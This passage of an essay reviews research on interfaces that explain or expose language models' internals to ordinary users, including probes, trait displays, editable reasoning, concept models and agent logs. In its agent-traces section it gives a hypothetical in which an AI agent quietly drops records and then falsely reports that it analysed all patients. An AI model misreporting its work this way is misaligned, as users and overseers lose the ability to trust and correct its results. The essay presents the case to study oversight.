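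People don't necessarily use such freedom well either. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, observed 77 people who used a GPT-4 chatbot to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies. Participants could question it as much as they liked and had a search engine open beside it. The researchers measured overreliance by how far the errors affected the finished work, a measure closer to everyday use than a yes-or-no judgment.

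People who relied on the chatbot less tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted. Those who relied on it more tended to copy whole sections. Some of them hesitated and asked a follow-up question, but accepted the error anyway. These are correlations, and the researchers had told participants to use the chatbot and take the work seriously or risk lower pay, which may have encouraged reliance. Still, a search can turn up something that contradicts the error, while a follow-up question only gets more text from the source that made it.

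A fairer test of the embodied account would separate acting from the information it produces. One group could change details in their questions and see how a chatbot's answers changed. Each person in a second group would read a record of one first-group member's changes and the chatbot's answers, but couldn't make any changes themselves. If the first group was then better at judging new answers, acting itself would have some benefit. If both groups did equally well, the benefit would come from seeing how the answers varied, which a chatbot could simply show people.

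## Experiments that show users a model's internal state

A chatbot could also show people part of its internal state while they use it. Some readings of that state take a fraction of a second, and a few researchers have shown them to ordinary users. Pafla and colleagues conclude that accounts of a model's internals cannot be an everyday resource, but they base this mainly on circuit tracing, which takes hours even for a short prompt.

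Displays that show users a model's internal state are still rare. In *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) sorted existing interfaces by what people can do with them: inspect a model's internal state, steer it (push the model's behaviour further in some direction) or edit it (change a specific part). They found that most of these interfaces serve expert auditors.

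### The chatbot's guesses about its user

At Harvard, Chen, Wu and colleagues built TalkTuner, a prototype described in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). A panel beside an ordinary chat window shows the model's guesses about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Each guess comes with a percentage, and the user can pin it at 0% or 100% and get a new answer.

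The percentages come from probes, which are simple formulas that turn activations into a probability:

p = σ(θ · x)

Here x is the list of activations for one token, θ is a list of learned weights, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers trained the probes for Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model, on conversations in which language models had played users of a given age, gender and so on. When a user pins a guess, the program adds a multiple N of a learned direction v to the activations while the model writes its answer:

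x′ = x + N × v

To check that this changed the answers as intended, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style your hair for a formal event, and had the model answer each one twice, with opposite settings. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the settings for 93% to 100% of the questions. Some effects were less expected. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

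Nineteen people then used TalkTuner to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Many changed the settings to see what the chatbot would tell other people. One had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days when he set his status to low. Three people got longer and more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. A woman who also got better answers that way said it made her sad that the best settings didn't match her own profile.

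The panel correctly identified users' age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns, and its accuracy surprised several users. But all 19 participants were adults with degrees, and 11 were women, so a panel that always displayed "adult", "college" and "female" would have been right more than 80% of the time. The 78% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the model infers these traits.

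The panel was more useful as a guide to the model. One man, who had not mentioned his gender, kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the panel showed that the model had classified him as a woman. This explained the suggestions, and he could correct the error with a click. Chen and colleagues saw this pattern several times. The man's case is a good counterexample to the claim that internal accounts can't help everyday users, because he would not have learned of the guess from the conversation and needed no expertise to know that it was wrong.

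The study didn't measure whether people with the panel judged answers better. A user who suspected a bias would also have to repeat the comparison with other questions before drawing conclusions. The researchers chose the categories themselves, and they dropped an initial non-binary option partly because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation. The panel's "female" and "low status" labels may partly reflect stereotypes that a language model reproduced when generating the training conversations.

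### A chart of the chatbot's character

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) of the MIT Media Lab displayed the chatbot's character instead of the user's. They asked 80 people to create a companion for emotional support by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. About half of them saw a round chart that predicted how empathetic, toxic and sycophantic (given to flattery and agreement) their chatbot would be, among other traits.

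To find a direction for empathy in a small Llama model, the researchers had another model write five pairs of opposite instructions. One told the chatbot to respond with compassion, for example, and its opposite told it to focus only on facts and dismiss the person's feelings. The chatbot answered 40 questions under each instruction, such as how to support a friend who had lost their job. That gave 400 replies. GPT-4.1-mini threw out those that didn't express the intended trait, and the direction was the difference between two averages:

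v = average activations when empathetic − average activations when unempathetic

The researchers did the same for seven other traits. The chart showed how far the activations at the end of the user's system prompt pointed along each trait's direction. To check these scores, the researchers had a model write prompts that expressed each trait at five levels, then measured how much of the variation in the scores the levels accounted for (R²). R² was between 0.73 and 0.90 for five traits, including empathy, and just under 0.6 for sycophancy and encouragement. It was only 0.34 for hallucination, the habit of making things up. Users saw all these traits on the same chart, although the hallucination score was much less reliable.

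Before seeing any chart, participants predicted the scores. Their average prediction differed significantly from the actual score for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, counting opposites such as "honest" and "sycophantic" separately. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic and honest, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. Karny and colleagues take this as evidence that users can't reliably anticipate how a chatbot will behave.

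That conclusion is too strong. For all 15 traits, people who predicted a higher score tended to get one, and for empathy the correlation was 0.68. They had a fair idea of which prompts would make a chatbot more empathetic, but their predicted scores didn't match the scale. The researchers set the top of the scale at the highest score among their own test prompts, which participants couldn't have known. They acknowledge that converting the coarse ratings may have made people's predictions look more extreme than they were.

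People rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7, but it didn't change what they made. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 for those who didn't, and the finished chatbots had similar scores. Trust at the end was higher with the chart, at 5.60 against 5.13 out of 7. But trust had not risen significantly more in that group during the study, so the chart may not be the reason. One participant had asked for honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot wasn't prioritising it, and then got false information from the chatbot. Such a warning could be valuable, but one case doesn't show that the chart generally warns users when it should.

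### A reading that follows the conversation

A chatbot's manner can change during a conversation, so the same researchers next built a display that updates after every message. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, tested it on 246 people with a larger Llama model and six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. The score for each trait was

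s = (a · v) ÷ ‖v‖²

where v is the trait's direction, ‖v‖ is its length, and a is the list of activations at the last token of the user's message, just before the model starts its reply. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If v is (2, 0) and a is (1, 5), then s = (1 × 2 + 5 × 0) ÷ 4 = 0.5. The 5 makes no difference because it lies in a direction unrelated to the trait. The researchers then rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1, so that on the empathy scale a negative score appears as "unempathetic".

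Everyone took part in two sessions, one with a standard assistant and one with a bolder chatbot willing to play any character. In each, they read the system prompt, predicted the six traits, chatted freely for ten minutes and then rated the traits again. Nobody saw a display in the first session, which provided a baseline. In the second, the researchers assigned people at random to one of three conditions:

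| Condition | What people saw in the second session |
|---|---|
| Control | A list of the traits with definitions |
| Static | A chart of the scores computed from the system prompt alone |
| Dynamic | The same chart updated after each message, a history of one trait at a time, and a note on the trait that had just changed most |

The main outcome was calibration error, the typical distance between a person's ratings and the scores:

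error = √( ⅙ × Σ (rating − score)² )

The sum runs over the six traits, and each trait's score is its average over the conversation. People who saw either display had average errors about a third of a standard deviation smaller than the control group's (d = −0.36), so roughly 64% of people with a display did better than the average person without one. People who saw the dynamic display had smaller errors than those who saw the static one (d = −0.32). When the researchers compared people's ratings with the scores at the end of the conversation instead of the average, the dynamic display had no significant advantage. The displays helped most with the role-playing chatbot, whose scores varied more.

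People in the control group also became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, while people with displays did not. Karny and colleagues suggest that the displays tempered overconfidence. The evidence is weak, because the increase in the control group was barely significant (p = 0.046), and a significant change in one group but not in another doesn't show that the groups differ.

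### Marked against the display

The experiment shows that people can read a display of the chatbot's internal state and that it influences their ratings. It doesn't show that they came to understand the chatbot better, because the "correct" answer was a score that came from the same activations as the display. Someone who ignored the chatbot's replies and copied the numbers from the dynamic chart would have done very well.

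Karny and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation, so they couldn't read the answer off the screen at the end. But the dynamic display updated the scores after each message and kept a history, so participants could roughly average the scores without considering any of the replies.

The results from the first session make the problem more serious. Without a display, people's errors were about 0.57 to 0.63 before the chat and 0.64 to 0.69 after it. Suppose someone picked ratings at random between −1 and 1. For a trait with score s, the typical error would be

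√(⅓ + s²)

which is 0.58 for a score of 0 and 0.70 for a score of 0.4. So after ten minutes of conversation, people agreed with the scores about as well as random numbers might have. The researchers conclude that people are badly miscalibrated. It is at least as plausible that "empathetic" and "robotic" mean one thing to people reading replies and another in the formula.

### "Very kind and empathetic"

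One participant, P224, asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration. P224 found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible empathy rating, +1. The chatbot's empathy score had been negative after every message and averaged −0.38, so the study counted P224's rating as a large error. P224 had seen the display but preferred to judge the text, saying, "I can read how the AI responded".

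P224 was marked wrong by a measure of empathy that the researchers built with two language models. One model wrote the contrasting instructions, the other judged which replies expressed them, and the researchers named the resulting direction. In their example, the unempathetic instruction was to focus only on facts. A direction built from such pairs may partly separate emotional talk from practical talk. Useful tips on audiobook narration could then score as unempathetic, even if the chatbot phrased them kindly. If so, this is an inscription error, and the researchers compounded it by marking users down for not sharing the category they had imposed.

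The minus sign is also doubtful, because the direction v is the difference between two averages, but the formula measures from zero instead of from the midpoint between them. Suppose that, along the empathy direction, empathetic replies averaged −1 and unempathetic ones −3, a difference of 2. A conversation at −1.2 would be close to the empathetic average, but its score would be (−1.2 × 2) ÷ 4 = −0.6, and the display would label it unempathetic. Nobody can tell from the formula whether the real values are like this. The rescaling wouldn't correct the problem, because it stretches positive and negative scores without moving the zero.

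To validate their scores, the researchers had Claude write system prompts for each trait at ten levels. The levels accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the scores for every trait (an R² of at least 0.9). Three people, one of them an author, then rated 60 of these prompts and were off by about one level on average. In simulated conversations, messages designed to bring out a trait also moved its score in the right direction. This is good evidence that the scores respond to instructions about empathy. But adding a constant to every score would leave R² unchanged, so R² can't show which score is neutral. The three people also rated instructions, while P224 was rating replies.

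Their deeper defence is that a model's text may not show what is happening inside it. A model might go along with a user's mistaken belief without this showing in its reply, only in its activations. This is a fair argument in the case of sycophancy, where a polite answer can conceal a bad reason for giving it. It is weaker for empathy, since most people want an empathetic reply to respond well to their situation, and P224 was in a good position to judge whether it did.

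The scores sometimes agreed with people's impressions. P146 had only the static chart, which indicated slight empathy, but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7. The score, which P146 couldn't see, had dropped to about −0.5 after the conversation turned to retirement savings. So the reading has some meaning, but because the researchers picked these cases, we can't use them to judge how often it matches what people notice.

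Two additions to the experiment would help. Other people could read the conversations without the display and rate the replies. If their ratings agreed with the scores better than the control group's did, the display would be correcting users' mistakes. The researchers could also show some users the scores from somebody else's conversation. If those users' ratings moved just as far towards the wrong scores, this would show that the display is persuasive whether or not it is accurate.

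### Dragging Paris onto Rome

The MIT displays only let people view a model's internal state, but *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lets beginners intervene in a model with 70 billion weights from a web browser. For each token in a prompt, it displays a row of cells, one per layer, each showing the token the model would rank as most likely if it stopped at that layer. This technique, called the logit lens, takes the step that the model normally uses at the end to produce token probabilities and applies it to earlier layers as well.

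The second technique, activation patching, tests whether the model uses what a cell contains. A user enters "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in the city of", which it completes with "Rome". The user then drags a cell from the word "Tower" onto the last part of "Colosseum" at the same layer. The program reruns the second prompt with the copied activations in that position, and the model now answers "Paris". The information in the copied cell was therefore enough to change the answer, though it may also be stored elsewhere.

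The idea for the tool came from a workshop where 13 philosophy students used the logit lens through a programming notebook. Nine of the ten who finished found something that looked interesting. One student gave the model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank highly in several middle layers before the final prediction, "co", presumably the start of "copilot". But the student didn't know how to generalize from this, and several others wanted to change something and see what happened. One student said they now understood "a lot less" about how language models work. That may have been progress, since the students whose confidence fell had been the most confident at the start.

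In the main study, 61 people without formal AI training used either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how a small language model is built. Afterwards, the PatchLens group correctly answered an average of 7.44 of 13 questions about language models, and the other group 8.66. The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few people the study could reliably detect only gaps of 2.2 questions or more. The data still rule out any sizeable advantage for PatchLens.

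The tools differed much more in what people did with them. With PatchLens, 21 of 32 people wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 with Transformer Explainer. This is partly because PatchLens shows nothing until someone runs a prompt, and its tutorial suggests trying one's own, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with an example. Still, people wrote good prompts. The tutorial contained the prompt "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is", which shows that the model has only the text it is given. One person tried the same with a favorite kind of pet, and also asked for their mother's name, claiming to have told the model the day before. Another stated a favorite color in the prompt and then asked the model what it was. Someone could repeat these small experiments with any chatbot.

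PatchLens users also found the work slightly less demanding, but they overestimated what they had learned. They rated their understanding about as highly as the other group did, but answered only 57% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% for the other group. Even after moving activations around inside a large model, one of their weakest topics was whether to take a chatbot's stated confidence and its account of its own reasons at face value, which is what matters most when they next read a chatbot's explanation.

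### When a reading is something to act on

Pafla and colleagues call a system explainable if people can inspect, change and hold to account some lasting structure in it. TalkTuner's guess about the user's gender meets much of this standard, although it comes from inside the model. The guess stays on the screen, and pinning it changes the answers in a direction the user can predict. So where a reading comes from doesn't determine whether it can help an everyday user.

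Whether users can find out that a reading is wrong matters more. People know their own age and gender, so they can check those readings. They could test a sycophancy score by telling the chatbot something false and seeing whether it agrees, and the display could include this test whenever the score is high. P224 had no such way to test the empathy score, because the display didn't show what an unempathetic model would do differently. Without such a prediction, a user who disagrees with the score can only defer to it or ignore it.

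A reading also has to be relevant to what the person is trying to do. Someone could use PatchLens on the leftover rice question by dragging a cell from "fridge" onto "counter" and watching whether the answer changed. They would learn at which layer the storage place affected the answer, but that wouldn't help them decide what to do with the rice. A panel would be more useful if it showed that the chatbot had assumed the user was a healthy young adult, when the rice was for a frail grandparent. The user wouldn't otherwise have known to correct that assumption, and could do so by typing, without any control over the activations.

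Someone has to choose such assumptions in advance and train a probe for each, and only people with access to the model's activations can run the probes. For most popular chatbots, only the company has that access, and it has an interest in making its product look good. Karny and colleagues warn that a provider could display less sycophancy than it measures. A guess is somewhat harder to fake if users can change it, because they can see whether the answers change too.

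## Prototypes that let users edit, probe and repair

TalkTuner's users could correct one of the chatbot's guesses and see the answers change. Other prototypes let users edit things such as a model's written reasoning, the concepts it works with and the plan it is about to carry out. In most of these designs a user's edit can affect the result, but few researchers have tested whether being able to edit helps people catch more mistakes.

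### Reasoning as a tree

The chain of thought is an obvious thing to make editable, because the model writes it before the answer and the answer can depend on it. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a program that displays the reasoning of the model DeepSeek-R1 as a tree of text boxes sorted by topic. Users can rewrite, delete or add boxes. When the reasoning involves something only the user knows, such as the budget for a trip, Hippo pauses and prompts the user for it. When the user has finished, Hippo replaces the original reasoning with the edited text, and R1 writes its answer from there.

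Sixteen people used Hippo and a simpler program that let them edit the reasoning as ordinary prose. With each program they considered a dilemma, such as whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money but resent help. On seven-point scales, they rated their control over the reasoning at 5.75 with Hippo and 4.19 with the simpler program, and their ability to make sense of it at 6.44 and 5.19. They were not significantly more satisfied with Hippo's answers. Pang and colleagues compared nine ratings, and only the differences in control and sense-making remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

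People seldom edited the reasoning unless Hippo gave them a question to answer. With plain text, only four of the 16 participants added their own experiences or opinions, and one explained, "I don't know where to start". With Hippo, everyone answered some of the questions. One participant wrote that a friend tended to gaslight people, and the advice then covered what to do if that happened. An ordinary chatbot would probably have used that detail too if the participant had typed it in, but the study did not include that comparison.

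Pang and colleagues do not claim that the edits made the answers better. Seven people were more cautious about the final answer with Hippo, and seven were less so. One of the less cautious expected the answer to agree with their feedback. That is a poor reason to trust it, because an answer can agree with the user and still be wrong.

Hippo also highlights related boxes in the tree when the user points at a sentence in the answer. GPT-4o picks these boxes by comparing their meaning with the sentence, so a highlighted box may have had no influence on it, even though the highlighting seems to show where the sentence came from. To find out, the user would have to delete the box and generate the answer several times, since the wording varies even when the tree stays the same.

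### Marking the faulty step

To repair a chain of thought, a user first has to find the fault, and the chain may contain a hundred steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool for finding such faults. It splits the reasoning into sentences and uses a language model to work out which earlier sentences each one relies on. It checks factual sentences against web searches and translates inferences into formal logic, so that a solver can test whether they follow from their premises. It shows suspect steps in red, with arcs to the later steps that rely on them.

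One participant used it on a question about how many times a certain baseball player had batted in 1977. The model had recalled some statistics and marked them as uncertain. By following the arcs, he saw that later steps repeated the figures as facts, although the model had found no new evidence for them.

The red marks are often wrong. Chen and colleagues had people label errors in 13 chains of thought containing 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the steps it marked were errors. GPT-5, given a simple instruction, found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its marks were correct. In four of the 13 chains, more than 90% of ReasonDiag's marks were false alarms, partly because one mistaken mark can make the steps that follow look faulty too.

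Chen and colleagues argue that missed errors are worse than false alarms, because users can check a short list of suspected errors more easily than a whole chain. This is reasonable for users who can do the checking. But the model later corrected some of the true errors, so a correctly marked error doesn't mean the answer is wrong. The arcs also connect sentences by their content, so ReasonDiag could draw a tidy tree of reasons even if the model reached its answer in some other way.

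Sixteen people who tried the program rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. They had no other tool to compare it with, so the study doesn't show that they found more errors than they would have by reading the text. They couldn't edit anything, and several complained that the program marks a problem without resolving it.

Access to the reasoning is a more basic obstacle. According to a survey by Chen and colleagues, in March 2026 the chat applications of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI displayed only summaries of their models' reasoning, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral displayed the reasoning itself. Editing a summary would not change the reasoning text that the model had used.

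### Steps that people can check

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) reports an August 2026 experiment that combined checking with repair and measured how well people did. A language model wrote its solutions to school mathematics problems in self-contained steps. Each step contains its goal, the facts it uses and a partial result, and a click highlights the earlier parts it depends on. If users find a mistake, they comment on that step. The program keeps everything before it and has the model rewrite the rest, so users know which steps will stay the same but can't be sure what the new ones will contain.

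The format did not make the larger models less accurate. The model used in the experiment, Llama 3.3 70B, solved 95.9% of the test problems with it and 95.3% with an ordinary chain of thought. But solutions in the format were about three times as long.

Eighty people then each judged four solutions, two of which were wrong, and tried to correct the ones they thought were wrong. Schröppel had excluded 42 others, many because they repeatedly copied text out of the study and could have used it to get outside help.

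| | Checkable steps | Ordinary chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who spotted at least one mistake | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |
| Wrong solutions put right, among those people | 36% | 60% |

People preferred the checkable steps, but Schröppel found no significant difference in how well they judged or corrected solutions, and both averages were lower with the new format. The most worrying result is in the fourth row, which comes from a note on how many people the correction figures cover. Of the people with checkable steps, 35% spotted a mistake, compared with 56% of the others. By a standard test, a gap that large would turn up by chance about 6% of the time if the format made no difference. That isn't enough to conclude that the format did harm, but the experiment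 gives no reason to think it helped.

Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefits. The neat layout may also have made wrong solutions look more careful than they were. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about Hippo and ReasonDiag, whose evaluations relied mainly on ratings and interviews.

### Notes in the margin

In *Interpretative Interfaces*, Benabdallah (2026) wants readers to work with a model's activations instead of its prose. She compares language models to early medieval books, which only a few experts could use. Margins helped open books to other readers by giving them room to add comments and objections. In her design, a reader picks a token and follows it through the model's layers, watching its position shift on a two-dimensional map as the model processes the context. The reader can attach notes along the way, building what Benabdallah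 calls a "glossed model".

This proposal is at an early stage. The prototype uses GPT-2, and workshops with scientists, teachers and artists are still to come. Benabdallah writes of letting people intervene in a model, but the actions she describes (selecting, following, comparing and annotating) don't change the output. PatchLens already lets beginners change the output of a much larger model. A note can still help its author think, as a note in a book does. But a scientist who wrote "this is where the meaning changes" would need to intervene in the model to find out whether it used that change.

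She also plans several ways to draw the layers, including grids, constellations and overlays, because each makes some patterns easy to see and hides others. This is a sensible precaution against mistaking a feature of the drawing for a feature of the model.

### Answers routed through named concepts

Another approach is to build the model so that its answers have to pass through a set of named concepts. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced such concept bottleneck models in 2020, and Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, applied the idea to language models. To classify a review as good or bad, their model first computes how active each concept is, then adds up the results:

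score for class i = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ × aⱼ + bᵢ

Here aⱼ is the activity of concept j, Wᵢⱼ is its weight for class i, and bᵢ is a constant. Suppose "amazing flavours" has an activity of 2 and a weight of 1 for "good review", "overpriced" has an activity of 3 and a weight of −1, and everything else is 0. The score is 2 − 3 = −1. If a user switches off "overpriced", the score rises to 2.

Users can inspect this last step as easily as the clinic's score for chest pain, and they can calculate exactly how changing a concept's score would change the output. But the clinic's staff fill in the four items themselves, whereas here a large network scores each review on concepts such as "overpriced", and nobody can follow how it does so.

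When Sun and colleagues switched off the concept labelled "overpriced" for a large set of reviews, the classification of 2,726 reviews changed from bad to good. Another language model classified 79% of these as complaining about high prices. The rest apparently changed for some other reason, so the label doesn't fully describe what the concept responds to.

The training method may be part of the problem. ChatGPT listed concepts for each class, and a program scored how closely each concept matched each training text. Sun and colleagues then set a concept's score to zero whenever the text belonged to a different class from the concept. For example, if "amazing flavours" was listed for good reviews, the model learned to keep it inactive for bad reviews, even those that praised the food. This correction raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points, but it also means that a concept partly represents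 the classification it is supposed to explain.

With the correction, the model's accuracy was within about half a percentage point of an ordinary model's on all four datasets, and slightly higher on two. Generating text is harder because a few concepts can't determine every word, so the version that writes text has a second channel of unlabelled units. To keep these units from replacing the concepts, Sun and colleagues trained them to carry as little information about the concepts as possible. They then turned up one concept, such as "sport", and had another model check whether the text matched it. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a separate language model assigns the text a lower probability. Higher perplexity often indicates less fluent writing.

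| Type of text | Matched the chosen concept | Perplexity with concepts | Perplexity of ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 82% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Business reviews | 95% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| News | 85% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Encyclopaedia topics | 76% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

Sun and colleagues regard these differences in perplexity as unimportant, since garbled text can reach about 500. Still, the concept model did worse on three of the four types, and its perplexity for business reviews was about double. The controls are also coarse. News had only four concepts (world, sport, business and technology), so a reader could ask for sports news but couldn't tell from the concepts why an article named one team as the favourite.

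### Thirty-three thousand concepts

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights that their company, Guide Labs, trained to use more than 33,000 concepts. Users can see how much each concept contributed to any piece of output. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), also from Guide Labs, demonstrates adding, removing and combining concepts while the model writes, without changing the prompt.

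Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. This comparison doesn't show how much the concepts affected its score, because Steerling-8B was also trained less. Madsen and colleagues made a better comparison by training a series of smaller models with and without concepts. They report that the concepts reduced performance slightly, and that the reduction did not grow as the models got larger.

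Writing 33,000 concepts and labelling a trillion words by hand would have been impossible, so a language model tagged millions of passages, a program sorted nearly 14 million different tags into clusters, and a language model named the clusters. To check the result, Madsen and colleagues gave nine people lists of words typical of the passages for 100 concepts. People judged the words to be a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and incoherent in 17%. In a second test on 34 concepts, people rated the machine-written names about as highly as names written by other people, and far above names taken from similar concepts.

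So the names mostly suit the passages, but this study didn't test whether they describe what the concepts do inside the model. People also only named and rated the concepts, and didn't use them to catch a wrong answer or get a better one.

Building concepts into a model brings back the worry about imposed categories, but Guide Labs is open about supplying them, so it isn't automatically an inscription error. Madsen and colleagues come close to that error when they call it surprising that larger models matched human concepts better. They had trained the models to match those concepts, and larger models usually learn such tasks better. The result is useful evidence that this kind of training works at scale, but it doesn't show which concepts a model would have formed without it.

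Pafla and colleagues also warn that fixed categories backed by an institution can start to govern people instead of just describing them. If a lender's model had a concept called "unstable employment", freelancers might change how they work to avoid the label. *Concept Layers* (2025) chooses concepts by automatically searching an existing ontology, which saves work but still gives the person who receives the answer no say in the choice.

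*Chat-CBM* (2025) lets users correct, add or remove concepts in ordinary language, and a language model reasons from the revised list to a classification. But this replaces the weighted sum, so users lose the guarantee that a given change has a given effect. A clinic could keep that guarantee and still update its concepts by letting staff propose new ones at any time but putting them into use only on announced dates.

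### Touch and seams

Some designers take the word "embodied" more literally. Their work goes by names such as tangible explainable AI and "graspable AI", AI that people can grasp with their hands as well as their minds. *Matters of Explanation* (Klumbytė and Draude, 2025) describes an instrument that the artist Mika Satomi made from used stuffed animals filled with conductive wool. When someone squeezes or strokes it, a machine-learning program turns the touch into vowel-like sounds. Klumbytė played it and began to notice which movements produced which sounds, although the patterns were sometimes hard to reproduce because nothing marked where the sensors were.

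The second example is a paper model of a pinball machine, which a workshop group made to explore how language models could be explained through touch. Klumbytė and Draude present both examples as illustrations from their own experience, not as full case studies. The instrument may give people a feel for how a trained program responds to new inputs. But a sound that the player can't reliably repeat is a weak basis for checking anything, and neither example explains a particular answer. Dourish had already objected to treating physical objects as the essence of embodied interaction. Four wooden switches on the clinic's wall would explain its score no better than four fields on a form, except perhaps to a group who could all see the switches.

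Upol Ehsan and colleagues propose seamful design, which doesn't need special hardware. A seam is a gap between what a system's makers assumed and the conditions in which people use it. Designers usually try to hide seams, but seamful design reveals the ones that would help users. Suppose developers built the clinic's assistant with data from a hospital where troponin results arrive within an hour, but at the clinic they take until evening. With a notice about this gap, the staff would know when to be wary of the assistant's advice. They couldn't change the model, but they could overrule it or wait for the result.

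Ehsan and colleagues tried their design process with 43 people, including AI practitioners and end users, who worked through realistic scenarios. The process helped them foresee harms, trace these to particular seams and think of ways to use that information. This is evidence that the process helps people plan a system, but it doesn't show whether notices about seams lead to better decisions in a working clinic. Testing that would require comparing staff who get the notices with staff who don't.

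### What agents leave behind

Pafla and colleagues aim their argument at open-ended chat, so it may not apply to systems that record tool use or other explicit steps. This exception is broad in late 2026, because many people use language models as agents, which search the web, run code and edit files over many steps. An agent typically leaves behind a plan, code, a log of its actions and the files it changed.

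Suppose Dana asks an agent what share of last month's chest-pain patients the clinic fast-tracked. The agent proposes to load the records, clean the data and work out the percentage, and Dana approves the plan. The agent then writes code that drops every patient without a troponin result, but reports that it analysed all the patients and that the share was 20%. The log shows that the program read 240 patients and kept 205. If Dana removes the line that drops patients and runs the code again, the same 41 fast-tracked patients make up 17% of the 240.

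| Trace | What a change to it does | How well it meets the test |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Running it again gives a result that follows from the change | Well, for people who can read it |
| Log written by the software that runs the tools | Nothing, since it is a record | Well for checking, not for repair |
| Plan | Directs the agent, but may not bind it | Only if other software enforces it |
| Files with earlier versions saved | Corrects or restores the work | Well, unless the effects have already spread |
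| The agent's closing report | Nothing | Poorly, because it is a self-explanation |

The code doesn't show why the agent dropped those patients, but Dana can correct the percentage without knowing. She does need to notice the problem, and the report gave her no reason to look. The log did, because its count of patients came from the software that ran the code, not from the agent. Dourish wanted accounts that users could edit to change a machine's behaviour. A log should not be editable, because people need a record that neither they nor the agent can alter to hold anyone to account.

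The plan looks like the easiest trace for a non-programmer to use, but a step such as "clean the data" could mean many things. The agent may also skip a step or add another if the plan is only text in its input. Users can rely on an edit when separate software blocks any action outside the approved steps, for instance by allowing access only to last month's records.

People have also found plans hard to judge. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju had 248 people work with agents on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and paying a credit card bill, to study the effects of involving people in the planning, the execution, or both. The agents could do well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary during execution, but people easily put too much trust in plans that only seemed plausible. People have the same difficulty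 with plausible explanations, and being able to edit a plan doesn't remove it.

In 2024, Majeed Kazemitabaar and colleagues ran a study closer to Dana's situation, in which 18 people used a language model to analyse data. In one version they could edit the model's assumptions, its plan and its code in turn, and in another they edited assumptions and code step by step. They reported that both versions gave them more control than an ordinary chat and made the work easier to check and correct. Editable assumptions might have helped Dana, if "exclude patients without a troponin result" had appeared on the list. But the study's findings are again people's own reports, which, given Schröppel's experiment, are weak evidence that people catch more errors.

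Longer tasks make this harder. Dana's code might be ten lines long, but an agent that works through the night can leave thousands of lines and a log that nobody has time to read. Each line still has a definite effect, as each item does in a forty-item score, but a person can no longer tell what the code will do as a whole. Dana also can't repair every action. She can restore a file or correct a percentage, but she can't recall an email that the agent has already sent to every patient. A useful design would stop the agent just before such an action and show her the actual message and list of recipients, since she would learn very little from approving "inform the patients" in a plan.

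## Explanation in workplaces and in court

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox who filmed people using a photocopier in the 1980s, argued that plans are always vague in the way that "inform the patients" is. Unlike most experiments, her study and later ones in hospitals cover people who already have a job to do and can turn to a colleague, a scan or the patient when a machine puzzles them. Courts and legislators, meanwhile, have had to decide what a company owes people its software turns down.

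### One copy instead of five

Customers had complained that a copier was too complicated. Suchman (1985) spent about 20 hours watching newcomers use it in offices and became as confused as they were, so she decided she needed video. *Plans and Situated Actions*, published as a book in 1987, analyses recordings of people's first attempts to use the copier with an "expert help system", a program that displayed instructions on an attached screen. Suchman gave the participants jobs that had caused trouble in offices and left them alone. Some worked in pairs and said aloud what they thought was going on, because they had to agree on what to do.

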